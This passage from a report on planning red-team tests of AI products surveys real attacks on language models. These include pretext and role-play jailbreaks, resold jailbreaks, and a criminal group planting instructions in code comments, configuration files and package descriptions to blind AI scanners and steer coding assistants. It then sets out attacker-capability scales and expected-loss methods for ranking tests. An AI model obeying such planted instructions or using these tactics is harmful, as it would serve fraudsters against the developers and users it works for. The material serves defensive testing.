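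The same two tricks were still in use in 2026. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a hacking group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and then asked about weaknesses in routers. It calls this "a simple form of prompt injection". The same edition covers PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that queries Gemini while it runs. The program gives the model a harmless role and asks it to work out the positions of buttons on a screen. The request looks like a geometry problem, but the program uses the answer to tap buttons on the victim's phone.

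### Buying access, stealing it, or doing without

Some attackers use jailbreaks that other people developed. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described underground services that resell jailbroken commercial models. One working jailbreak can serve many customers who don't need to understand it, so the number of people a team estimates could use an attack may be much larger than the number who could have invented it.

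Other attackers steal accounts. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) covers Google's September report, which found that average black-market prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during the year. Stolen accounts make bans less of a deterrent, since the attacker loses somebody else's account and can buy another, but the model's safeguards still apply.

Attackers can also avoid the AI companies altogether. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports, from the same research, that a China-linked group attacking US medical facilities ran its own model on cloud machines it had broken into. With this setup, no AI company can read the prompts or close an account, and the attacker can choose a model that refuses very little.

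In September, according to CyberInsider, Google had not yet seen attackers fully automate finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Two months later it reported something close. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for security updates to popular web software, works out from each update what the flaw was, writes an attack and launches it. Unlike the flaws in the September statement, these already have a fix. The system used both commercial and locally hosted models. Otto doesn't explain how the operators got the commercial models to carry out these tasks, and they may not have needed to try very hard, since they also had local models.

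These attacks differ from earlier ones mostly in speed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". The attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software.

Google (2026) said in February that it had seen no direct attacks on leading models or AI products by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient groups that often work for governments. It did frequently see model extraction by private companies, which means asking a model many questions to train a copy on the answers. Mitchell reports that by September some of these campaigns against Google involved more than 100 million prompts. The individual questions can be ordinary, so a red team that only looks for forbidden answers would miss one of the most frequent attacks Google has recorded.

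### Criminals who plant instructions in software

TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, is a counterexample to the web studies' suggestion that prompt injection is mainly a hobby. The group attacks the open-source software supply chain by tampering with packages that programmers download. It steals passwords and data through these packages, then sells what it steals or uses it for extortion.

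According to Google's September findings, the group aimed text at AI systems in several ways. Mitchell describes instructions in the comments of malicious code that were meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the dangerous part. The group also planted configuration files that pushed coding assistants to run its scripts. ITPro adds that the group doctored software package descriptions so that AI assistants would recommend malicious packages to developers.

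These are indirect prompt injections by people who want money, and they would count as "realized" under the ATLAS maturity levels. A search of web pages could easily miss them because the text is inside software packages and project folders. TeamPCP had an obvious reason to put it there, since coding assistants routinely read those files, often with permission to run commands, while a browser assistant may only be summarizing a page.

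Serious injections are rare on the web, but that is poor evidence about attacks on coding tools. A red team for a coding assistant should probably test package descriptions, code comments and configuration files before any of the 54 templates. For a browser assistant, the reverse order might well be better.

### Are real attackers unsophisticated?

The attackers whom researchers and companies have caught mostly used simple methods against AI. But they may not be typical of attackers in general, so we can't conclude from their methods that real attackers are unsophisticated or that red teams can stick to simple attacks.

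Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tell the AI to abandon its task. But many of their search phrases were versions of that instruction, so the search would have missed an injection written to look like useful product information. They call their result a lower bound and say the injections they may have missed include disguised, non-English and previously unseen ones, as well as instructions inside images.

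Some arithmetic shows how far this could distort the picture. Let n be the true share of injections that use new wording. The share of new wording among the injections that a search finds is

(n × catch rate for new wording) ÷ (n × catch rate for new wording + (1 − n) × catch rate for known wording)

Suppose, for illustration, that a phrase search catches 80% of injections with known wording and 2% of those with new wording. If 10% of all injections have new wording, those injections make up 0.3% of the findings. If half do, they still make up only 2.4%. In either case, a researcher would see almost nothing but familiar phrases, and could hardly tell from the findings how common new wording is.

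Both web studies appear to miss some attacks. Khodayari and colleagues mention a report in which Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found disguised and changing injections in its own records of internet traffic. They also note that a hostile site can show an injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including the crawler that builds the Common Crawl archive. Both studies also leave out most social media, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login.

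A better estimate seems feasible. Khodayari and colleagues ruled out AI-based detection because running it on more than a billion pages would cost too much, but a random sample would be enough. Ten million pages should include about 80 with injections that phrase lists can detect. If a detector that doesn't depend on set phrases found 80 more, that would be a first measure of how many the lists miss. The sample would have to cover many sites because the injections cluster on a few hosts, and people would have to check a lot of false alarms.

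The AI companies' reports have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which Anthropic had found and stopped. Such a report can't include an attacker whose story was good enough to arouse no suspicion. The reports also describe selected cases without saying how many people tried a false pretext or how many succeeded, so a red team can't use them to calculate an attack's frequency or success rate.

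Noisy attackers are easier to catch as well. According to Markovic, Google says the automated attack tools it has seen "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders. Slower, more careful operators would leave fewer traces. Attacks on companies' internal assistants are mostly missing too, for much the same reasons that keep them out of ATLAS.

Some attackers are clearly capable of developing new attacks. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had prepared an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool, and had very probably used AI to develop it. Otto reports that attackers exploited 22 such unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. All of these were flaws in ordinary software, so they aren't evidence that anyone is inventing new jailbreaks. They do suggest that attackers will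 put effort into new methods when old ones won't get them in, but attackers don't need a better jailbreak if a story about a hacking contest is enough to get a model's help.

A red team can still use the field data to decide which attacks to include. Attackers have used false pretexts, expert roles and split-up tasks to get past real safeguards, so a team testing a general chatbot should include all three. It should also keep trying after the first refusal, since the attacker in Joyce's account was refused and then succeeded with a different story.

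## Describing the attacker: skill, access, time and money

Field data cover only the attackers somebody noticed, so a red team has to make assumptions about the rest. "Someone might get the recipe out of the assistant" is too vague to use because it gives a tester no reason to stop. "A contestant with a free account, one evening and no training might get it out" limits the test to one account, about four hours, and whatever such a person could find online.

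### Goals, access and knowledge

NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, as the 2025 edition did. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises three of the objectives: stopping a system from working, making it work wrongly, and exposing sensitive data. Cisco describes a fourth, misuse, which applies only to generative AI and means using the system's abilities for harmful ends.

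All four could happen to the baking website. A rival might disable the assistant on the morning of the competition. The tin manufacturer wants it to recommend the wrong tin, and the contestant wants it to reveal a secret. Someone with no interest in baking might use it to write scam emails.

Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the system. The manufacturer can post reviews, so a tester playing the manufacturer should post reviews and not chat with the assistant. Knowledge is harder to limit, because testers usually have the owner's help and can look up the assistant's hidden instructions. If they do, their result applies to an attacker who has also seen the instructions, such as a former employee. Giving testers the instructions can still be a fair shortcut if a stranger could extract them from the assistant within an hour, because the testers can then spend that hour on something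 else.

None of this tells a tester how long to keep trying, or how much to spend.

### Five levels of resources

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND proposed a scale for describing attackers who try to steal a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND defined five levels of "operational capacity". Attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can.

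| Level | Kind of operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | A skilled hacker working alone, with moderate effort |
| OC3 | Organised crime or an insider | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | Routine state operation | A state hacking group on an ordinary assignment |
| OC5 | Top-priority state operation | An intelligence agency with a team dedicated to one target |

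The levels describe operations, so the same group can be at different levels at different times. A capable criminal group, for example, is at OC2 when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies.

RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored each from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for attackers at each level. A defence becomes necessary at the lowest level where the attack it stops scores above 1. A red team could apply the same rule by naming the strongest attacker its client wants to withstand and dropping every attack that scores 1 for that attacker. Eight of the 38 score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a client who only worries about criminals could drop those eight, about a fifth of the list.

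The levels are easier to reuse than the scores. RAND left out prompt injection unless it leads to running code, which excludes most of what a chatbot's red team tests, and its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. But the levels put attackers on a single scale, which hides differences in access. The disgruntled employee may have less skill than the criminal group at the same level, but already has inside access. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the five levels to research secrets. Some of these can leak in one brief conversation, and for those, inside access could matter more than hacking skill.

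There is no accepted standard for red teaming against OC5. For *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible AI security projects. Specifications for "top-tier" red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, though they are not among the ten projects the experts rated most important. Until somebody writes these specifications, a company that pays for a test against state attackers has little to compare it with. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could profit from such a standard. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but the conflict of interest is still a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact ranking.

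Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help show that they comply with EU law. The code asks for testers who are at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people who would realistically misuse it in the scenario under study. For security, it defines one kind of attacker, a "non-state external threat", as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This attacker is close to OC3 and starts with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

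Most teams cannot put in as many hours as such an attacker. If "several months" means four, the attacker has 40 person-months, while two testers working for two weeks have about one. The owner can make up some of the difference by giving the testers the hidden instructions, a supply of accounts, or a version of the product with one of its filters switched off. Each of these saves the testers work that a real attacker would have to do. The team has to judge how many months each one saves, and should record that judgement beside the result.

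### The attacker's own choice

People don't use every attack they can afford. Attack A is worth using only if

(chance that A succeeds × value of success) − cost of A

is higher than the same figure for every alternative, including doing nothing, which scores zero. The cost includes time, money and the risk of getting caught.

Suppose a fraudster wants a working piece of software and values their time at $25 an hour (the numbers in this example are invented). They could spend 40 hours and $100 on an elaborate jailbreak of a leading closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's service. They could try a quick cover story on the same model. Or they could rent a machine and run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The open-weight model does somewhat worse work, but it answers freely and nobody can ban the user.

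| Option | Chance of success | Value if it works | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate jailbreak | 60% | $2,000 | $1,100 | $100 |
| Open-weight model | 50% | $1,500 | $100 | $650 |
| Cover story | 20% | $2,000 | $25 | $375 |

The elaborate jailbreak has the best chance of success but the lowest net value. Its net value would exceed the open-weight model's only if it worked more than 87.5% of the time or if the closed model's software were worth over $2,900.

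The fraudster will probably still start with the cover story, because a failure costs only $25 and leaves the open-weight model available. Trying the two in that order is worth 0.2 × $2,000 + 0.8 × $650 − $25, or $895. The elaborate jailbreak comes last, when the only alternative is to give up. A red team that ranked the three by success rate would put them in the opposite order.

Recent evidence on the open-weight option comes from Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. In September 2026 it sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged each answer and counted a violation if the answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli,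 2026) reports that the worst performer, an open-weight model, had violations on 44% of prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

So the cheap alternative exists, at least for many requests. The 44% probably understates how often an open-weight model can be made to help, since each prompt got a single attempt and someone who runs a model on their own machine can retrain it to refuse less. But a violation rate doesn't measure how good the help was, which matters just as much to the fraudster. Oathout and colleagues expect attackers to turn to the more permissive models. Their test didn't measure whether attackers do, but the China-linked group that ran its own model on hacked cloud machines is one example.

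An attacker can use an open-weight model instead of a jailbreak only when they want general help. Such a model can't supply a private fact like the winning recipe in a baking contest. A contestant who wants the recipe could instead guess the owner's password or persuade a judge to reveal it, so a red team for the baking site should compare the jailbreak with those methods.

Oathout and colleagues argue that a frontier model protects nobody by refusing to explain a port scanner, a common tool for finding open connection points on a network. They seem right about port scanners, but a general policy of not testing for requests that a rival's model already answers is risky, because every developer could subtract the help available elsewhere and conclude that its own model adds almost nothing. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) avoids this by measuring harm against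 the tools attackers had in 2023. A fixed date is safer for deciding how much harm a developer may add, though today's alternatives are the right comparison for predicting which attacks people will use.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a set of protections called ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections have two parts, each designed against a different kind of attacker.

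One part protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) places these attackers in scope:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams
- insiders without access to the systems that process the weights
- state-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted attacks

State programmes that target Anthropic specifically are out of scope, as are about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what these attackers can already do. Insiders who have or can request access to the systems that handle the model's weights are also out of scope. Anthropic added that exclusion in the same month as the launch. Before then, the only insiders its policy excluded were highly sophisticated ones working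 for a state.

"Out of scope" here means that Anthropic didn't promise to stop these attackers, not that they are unlikely. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A red team that takes its scope from a company policy should find out whether the company excluded an attacker because the danger is small or because the defence is expensive.

The other part of ASL-3 prevents misuse by a person or small group with something like an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic expects such attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it singles out universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions within a subject. An attacker who needs 40 answers could find one universal jailbreak instead of 40 tricks that each unlock a single answer. The jailbreak also has to leave the model's abilities mostly intact, since a novice can't easily tell a vague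 or wrong answer from a good one.

Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search, because then only its inventor needs any skill. It thinks a novice is less likely to invent or buy one, or to steal the model's weights. According to its announcement, the ASL-3 measures aren't meant to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal.

This description of the attacker affects which attacks people build. Anthropic pays outside hackers to break its filters and get answers to eight harmful biology questions. The payment rises with the number of questions a jailbreak gets answered, so a hacker who can get one good answer has a reason to keep working on the other seven. The maximum payment was $45,000 in February 2026, up from $26,000 the previous May.

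The assumption about time could be wrong. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out without further help. It still expects its filters to reduce the risk in that case, though with less confidence.

A mistake about access was more embarrassing. The February report calls it unlikely, though not implausible, that attackers would exploit an exemption from the filters. It counted a few hundred exempt users, not including a life-sciences company and a government product. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people over eleven months. Outside vendors had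 vetted them, many with screening too weak to stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. These people could have asked about biological weapons without a jailbreak, though that doesn't mean anyone did. A red team could have found the gap by sending one forbidden question through every route into the model, which takes far less skill than inventing a universal jailbreak.

The attacker also changes as the model improves. An expert who has little use for a weak model may want help from one that knows more than they do. By August 2026, Anthropic was warning about sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A test in which undergraduates ask obvious questions wouldn't cover these actors.

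### From red-team hours to estimated risk

Anthropic's argument is mostly qualitative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could quantify a similar argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The attacker in the paper's example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

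The calculation begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of a real project. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards. The developer records how many requests each red teamer has fulfilled after each hour, and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Banning red teamers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer tells them when a ban would have happened and adds hours to their total. A separate team tries to get new accounts to measure how many hours a ban should add.

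The result is a curve of requests fulfilled against time. The developer combines this curve with estimates from other sources of how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time and how long novices are willing to spend. The developer then calculates the risk with no assistant, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one. The most important figure is how much the risk with the guarded assistant exceeds the risk with none.

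As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year attempt a harmful project, and getting past the safeguards takes two months.

| Time they will spend | People | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.125 | 1.07 | 0.425 |

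A person with three months spends two of them getting past the safeguards. The remaining month gives them the same 0.1% chance of success as someone who has one month with an unguarded assistant. The unguarded assistant adds 0.945 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.3, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the added risk.

All of the remaining 0.3 comes from the five people who will spend a year. If there were ten such people instead of five, the added risk would double. Red teaming can't reveal how many there are, so the developer has to rely on surveys of experts. The method turns red-team hours into a risk estimate, but in a case like this one the estimate depends at least as much on the number of such people, which nobody has measured.

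Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and to have comparable resources and a real incentive to succeed. The testers' task is to push the risk estimate as high as they can. This gives them the same priorities as a patient attacker, since a method that unlocks many requests raises the estimate more than a trick that unlocks one.

### Skill that people can buy or download

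An attacker who lacks a skill can sometimes use the work of someone who has it. If an expert posts a universal jailbreak online, the two months in the table become an afternoon, even though the novices are no more skilled than before. The last column then matches the one before it, and expected successes rise from 0.425 to 1.07 a year.

Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having their red team keep working after the product's release and look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as a user would. The developer also buys jailbreaks if the price falls below what a novice might pay. A novice with $30,000 would have more to spend than many people expect of an amateur, so the team needs to know what jailbreaks sell for as well as how hard they are to invent.

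Anthropic thinks buying a jailbreak on the black market is unlikely to help a novice for long, because the seller would have to keep it from everyone who might report it and the buyer would risk detection. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against its filters. Its contractors found none in private forums either, though it concedes they may not have got into the right ones. Anthropic also took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks its own testers found, and slow repairs make a secret jailbreak worth more to a buyer.

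AI agents also reduce the need for skill by doing the work themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a hacktivist with stolen account keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator. Each sustained attacks on many victims, which would have taken a team of skilled operators a year earlier. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Much of the tooling that a suspected state group used in 2025 is now available to anyone as free software. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

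Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and nearly all of them involve breaking into ordinary computer systems. They still expose a problem with any scale that measures attackers in people and months. Ten professionals working for several months was a sensible description of a serious criminal operation in 2025. One person with AI agents may now be able to do much of the same work, and a red team that rates that person as OC1 will test too little.

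Even before agents, the cost of developing an attack from scratch was a poor guide to whether a state would use it. RAND points out that a state may have paid for a tool years ago and can reuse it for very little. An agent could put a lone fraudster in a similar position. If it cuts the cost of the elaborate jailbreak from $1,100 to $200, the net value rises from $100 to $1,000, which beats the open-weight model's $650, even though the jailbreak is no more likely to work. The same agent adds little to the value of the open-weight model, which was already cheap to use. Falling labour costs therefore help most with attacks that a red team would previously have dropped as too much trouble. The team should keep its cost estimates with the attacks it drops and review them whenever a new agent makes the work cheaper.

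## Ranking attacks by expected loss and by what a test would change

As labour gets cheaper, more attacks become worth trying, and a red team's list of candidates grows. To rank them, the team needs a scale that can compare a clumsy trick that thousands of people try with a clever one that two people try. Expected loss is such a scale:

expected loss = N × p × L

The expected loss from an attack over a given period is N × p × L, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss from each success. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) uses the same formula for an AI agent's ordinary failures, multiplying the number of sessions by the chance that a session fails and by the cost of a failure. A firm can look up how many sessions its agent handles, but it has to guess how many attacks are coming, and people attack more often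 when attacking is profitable.

### Four attacks on a refund agent

Suppose the baking website now runs a large online shop, and its assistant reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The red team is considering four attacks:

- Plain persuasion: a customer invents a story about a broken whisk.
- Copied email injection: someone finds a hidden instruction online and pastes it into an email to the shop.
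- Optimised suffix: an attacker adds a string of gibberish that a computer search has tuned to make the model comply.
- Persistent human: a practised fraudster works on the agent for days, changing the story after every refusal.

All the numbers below are invented.

| Attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss | Days to build the test | Expected loss per day |
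|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain persuasion | 2,000 | 2% | $50 | $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 |
| Copied email injection | 300 | 5% | $2,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
| Optimised suffix | 2 | 40% | $2,000 | $1,600 | 10 | $160 |
| Persistent human | 10 | 50% | $20,000 | $100,000 | 8 | $12,500 |

A team that ranks attacks by success rate starts with the persistent human attacker and then spends ten days on the suffix attack, which accounts for about 1% of the total expected loss. Ranking by expected loss keeps the persistent human attacker first but moves the suffix attack from second to last. Ranking by expected loss per day of work puts the email injection first, because its test takes only two days to build.

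With ten days, the team can test both the email injection and the persistent human, which together account for $130,000 of the $133,600 at stake. With only eight days, ranking by the daily figure would lead the team to build the injection test first. The persistent human test would then no longer fit, so the team would add plain persuasion, for a total of $32,000. It would do better to spend all eight days on the persistent human.

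The loss column also depends on whose losses the team counts. If an injected email makes the agent send a customer's address to a stranger, most of the harm falls on the customer, and a shop that counts only its own money will rank the attack too low. Other harms, such as helping someone build a weapon, can't sensibly be measured in money. A team can rank those attacks separately, by how many successes it expects at each level of severity.

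*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a single indicator can hide what each factor contributes. The paper is about attack success rates, but the same applies to expected loss, so the team should keep N, p and L in separate columns. Someone who thinks the shop gets 30 injected emails a year, not 300, can then correct that number without redoing the rest.

### Whose success rate?

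Of the three factors, p seems the easiest to estimate because red teams routinely measure success rates, but each rate applies only to the kind of attacker the testers imitated. If a trick works on 2% of tries and the tries are independent, p is 2% for a customer who asks once and 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, for one who asks 50 times.

N has to count the same kind of attempt that p measures. If the team multiplies the 64% by 2,000 single messages, plain persuasion appears to cost about $64,000 a year instead of the correct $2,000. If the 2,000 messages come from 40 people who each send up to 50 and stop at their first refund, the shop should expect about 25 successes, or roughly $1,300 in losses. For the persistent human in the table, an attempt is a whole campaign, including the refusals.

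Published rates often describe attackers with a lot of computing power. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) pooled six attack algorithms into a "synthetic red-teamer" that tried 727 prompts for each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked. Each request took about 30 minutes on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The rate is a fair estimate of p for an attacker with that much hardware and no fear of a ban, but not for the shop's customers, who lack the hardware and do fear a ban.

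The 64% figure is also correct only if every request has the same 2% chance of working. Suppose instead that two kinds of refund request out of a hundred always work and the other 98 never do. The average is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one kind at random and tries it 50 times succeeds only 2% of the time, because repeating a request that never works doesn't help. For most systems, the true chance of success in 50 tries will be between 2% and 64%, and it can't be worked out from the average rate alone.

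Chouldechova and colleagues gave two Llama 2 models the same 100 requests under 49 settings, sampling 49 answers to each request under every setting. The average success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. At the more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them had at least a small chance, and 49 tries were enough for those small chances to produce successes.

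Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. To define that quantity, a team has to state what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how often, and under what conditions they work. Teams can easily get the goals wrong. One widely used comparison of jailbreaks has 160 supposedly harmful requests, but between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without a jailbreak on the models tested. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests in the political category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The refund team would make the same mistake if its test cases included customers who were owed refunds.

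The choice of judge can even reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge based on fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the scores were 64% and 36%. The refund team can avoid this problem by checking whether money left the account.

Low success rates also take many tries to measure. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, a team that tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes, and might then drop an attack that works 40 times a year. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests reporting a curve of successes against the number of repeated requests. The team can then read p off the curve for a customer who tries once and for a fraudster who tries fifty times, without running the test again.

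### What a test is worth

A large expected loss is a reason to do something about an attack, but testing is only one option. The shop could also fix the suspected weakness straight away, or accept the risk.

In *Value of Information*, Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) set out the standard way to value a test, which they trace to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). A test's value is the expected loss of the best decision you can make now, minus the expected loss of the decisions you would make after learning the answer. They applied the method to HIV surveys, but it works for any decision under uncertainty.

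In the table, persistent fraudsters were assumed to cost the shop $100,000 a year. Suppose instead that the team doesn't know whether the agent has the weakness these fraudsters need. They will take $100,000 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. A fix, such as having staff approve large refunds, costs $40,000. Let q be the chance that the weakness exists.

Without a test, the shop can leave the agent alone, at an expected cost of q × $100,000, or pay $40,000 for the fix. It picks whichever is cheaper. With a perfect test, it pays for the fix only if the weakness is there, at an expected cost of q × $40,000. So

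value of a perfect test = (the smaller of q × $100,000 and $40,000) − q × $40,000

If q is 30%, the shop's best choice without a test is to do nothing, at an expected cost of $30,000. A perfect test lowers the expected cost to $12,000, so it is worth $18,000.

Real tests miss some weaknesses. If the test catches 80% of them, there is a 24% chance that it finds one and the shop pays $40,000 to fix it, and a 6% chance that it misses one and the shop loses $100,000. The expected cost is $9,600 + $6,000 = $15,600, which makes the test worth $14,400. If the test also wrongly flags 10% of sound agents, the shop sometimes pays for a fix it doesn't need, and the test's value drops to $11,600.

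A test that takes a skilled tester eight days at $1,500 a day costs $12,000. At that price, the test that catches 80% of weaknesses and raises no false alarms is worth running, with $2,400 to spare, but the one that raises false alarms isn't.

Now suppose the team is 95% sure that the weakness exists. Without a test, the shop would pay $40,000 for the fix. With a perfect test, it would pay $40,000 in 95% of cases, for an expected cost of $38,000. The test is worth $2,000, far less than it costs, so the shop should fix the weakness without testing. A test that misses one weakness in five would be worth nothing, because a clean result would still leave a 79% chance that the weakness was there, and the shop would pay for the fix anyway.

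A perfect test is worth the most, $24,000, when q is 40%. Fixing the agent and leaving it alone then have the same expected cost, so without the test the shop has no financial reason to prefer either.

### Attacks to fix, attacks to test

Applying this to all four attacks gives a different ranking from any of the earlier ones. The fix costs and the chances of a weakness are again made up.

| Attack | Yearly loss if the weakness exists | Cost of the fix | Chance it exists | Value of a perfect test |
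|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain persuasion | $2,000 | $10,000 | 90% | $0 |
| Copied email injection | $30,000 | $5,000 | 95% | $250 |
| Optimised suffix | $1,600 | $20,000 | 50% | $0 |
| Persistent human | $100,000 | $40,000 | 30% | $18,000 |

The email injection had the highest expected loss per day, but testing it is worth only $250. The shop should stop the agent from paying out based on an email alone and spend the testers' time on the persistent human, the only attack worth testing. Fixing plain persuasion or the suffix would cost more than the attack itself, so the shop wouldn't pay for either fix whatever a test found.

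Likely attacks are often in the same position as the email injection. If many people use an attack and it works on most similar products, the team already has good reason to expect it to work on this one. Leaving such an attack out of the test plan can be sensible, provided that somebody pays for the fix.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of testing. A test may show an engineer where the weakness lies, which makes the fix cheaper. A video of a successful attack may persuade a manager who wasn't convinced by a probability. The team also has to check that a fix works, but that is a separate test that informs a different decision. The calculation also ignores that one fix may stop several attacks. Staff approval for large refunds would probably catch the injected emails and the suffix as well as the persistent human, in which case the team should add up the losses from all three attacks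 before comparing them with the cost of the fix.

Nor can the method value a search for weaknesses that nobody has thought of, since the team has no q to start from.

### When nobody would act on the result

Zhang and Esposito prove that a test is worth nothing, however accurate it is, if the firm cannot respond to it because it has no capacity for repairs or has fixed the repair schedule in advance.

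Their own data come from an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The firm's reviewers scored a new batch of recordings roughly every two weeks, but the agent's behaviour changed through only three production releases in five months. The scores weren't necessarily wasted, because one release can include many repairs. But a finding that arrived just after the April release couldn't affect the live agent until July.

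The problem is worse for outside testers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience running FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and his co-author report that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for updates, and don't guarantee to act. In the refund example, a one-in-four chance that the shop acts would cut the value of the 80% test from $14,400 to $3,600. The eight days would pay off only if the chance were at least 83%.

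It therefore makes sense to agree on what a test result would change before building the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before developing it. For the refund agent, the shop's manager could agree in advance that if a tester gets $5,000 out of the agent, all large refunds will need staff approval from the following Monday. If the manager won't agree to any such change, the testers learn before they start work that the result may not change what the shop does.

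### What one variant reveals about its family

So far, we have assumed that each attack is tested once. In practice, the team can test many versions of an attack, and each result changes the estimate for the whole family of variants.

Suppose another family has the same $100,000 loss, $40,000 fix and 30% chance of a weakness, but each variant works 60% of the time on an agent with the weakness and 5% of the time on one without it. If the first variant succeeds, the chance of a weakness rises from 30% to 84%. The team should then fix the agent without testing a second variant, because even if that variant failed, the chance would still be 68%, well above the 40% at which the fix pays for itself.

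If the variants keep failing, each further one is worth less:

| Failures so far | Chance of a weakness | Value of one more variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $9,400 |
| 1 | 15% | $3,800 |
| 2 | 7% | $700 |
| 3 | 3% | $0 |

If a variant costs $2,000 to build, run and check, the team should stop after two failures. After three failures, a success would more likely be one of the 5% of flukes than a real success, so it wouldn't justify the fix on its own.

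*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) uses the same stopping rule for programs that have permission to break into computer systems. The program gathers information as long as another observation is worth more than the resources it uses, then attacks. The rule can end the search too early because it evaluates only the next observation, and two results together may change a decision that neither would change alone. A team with many attacks to choose between can use algorithms such as Thompson sampling to update its estimates.

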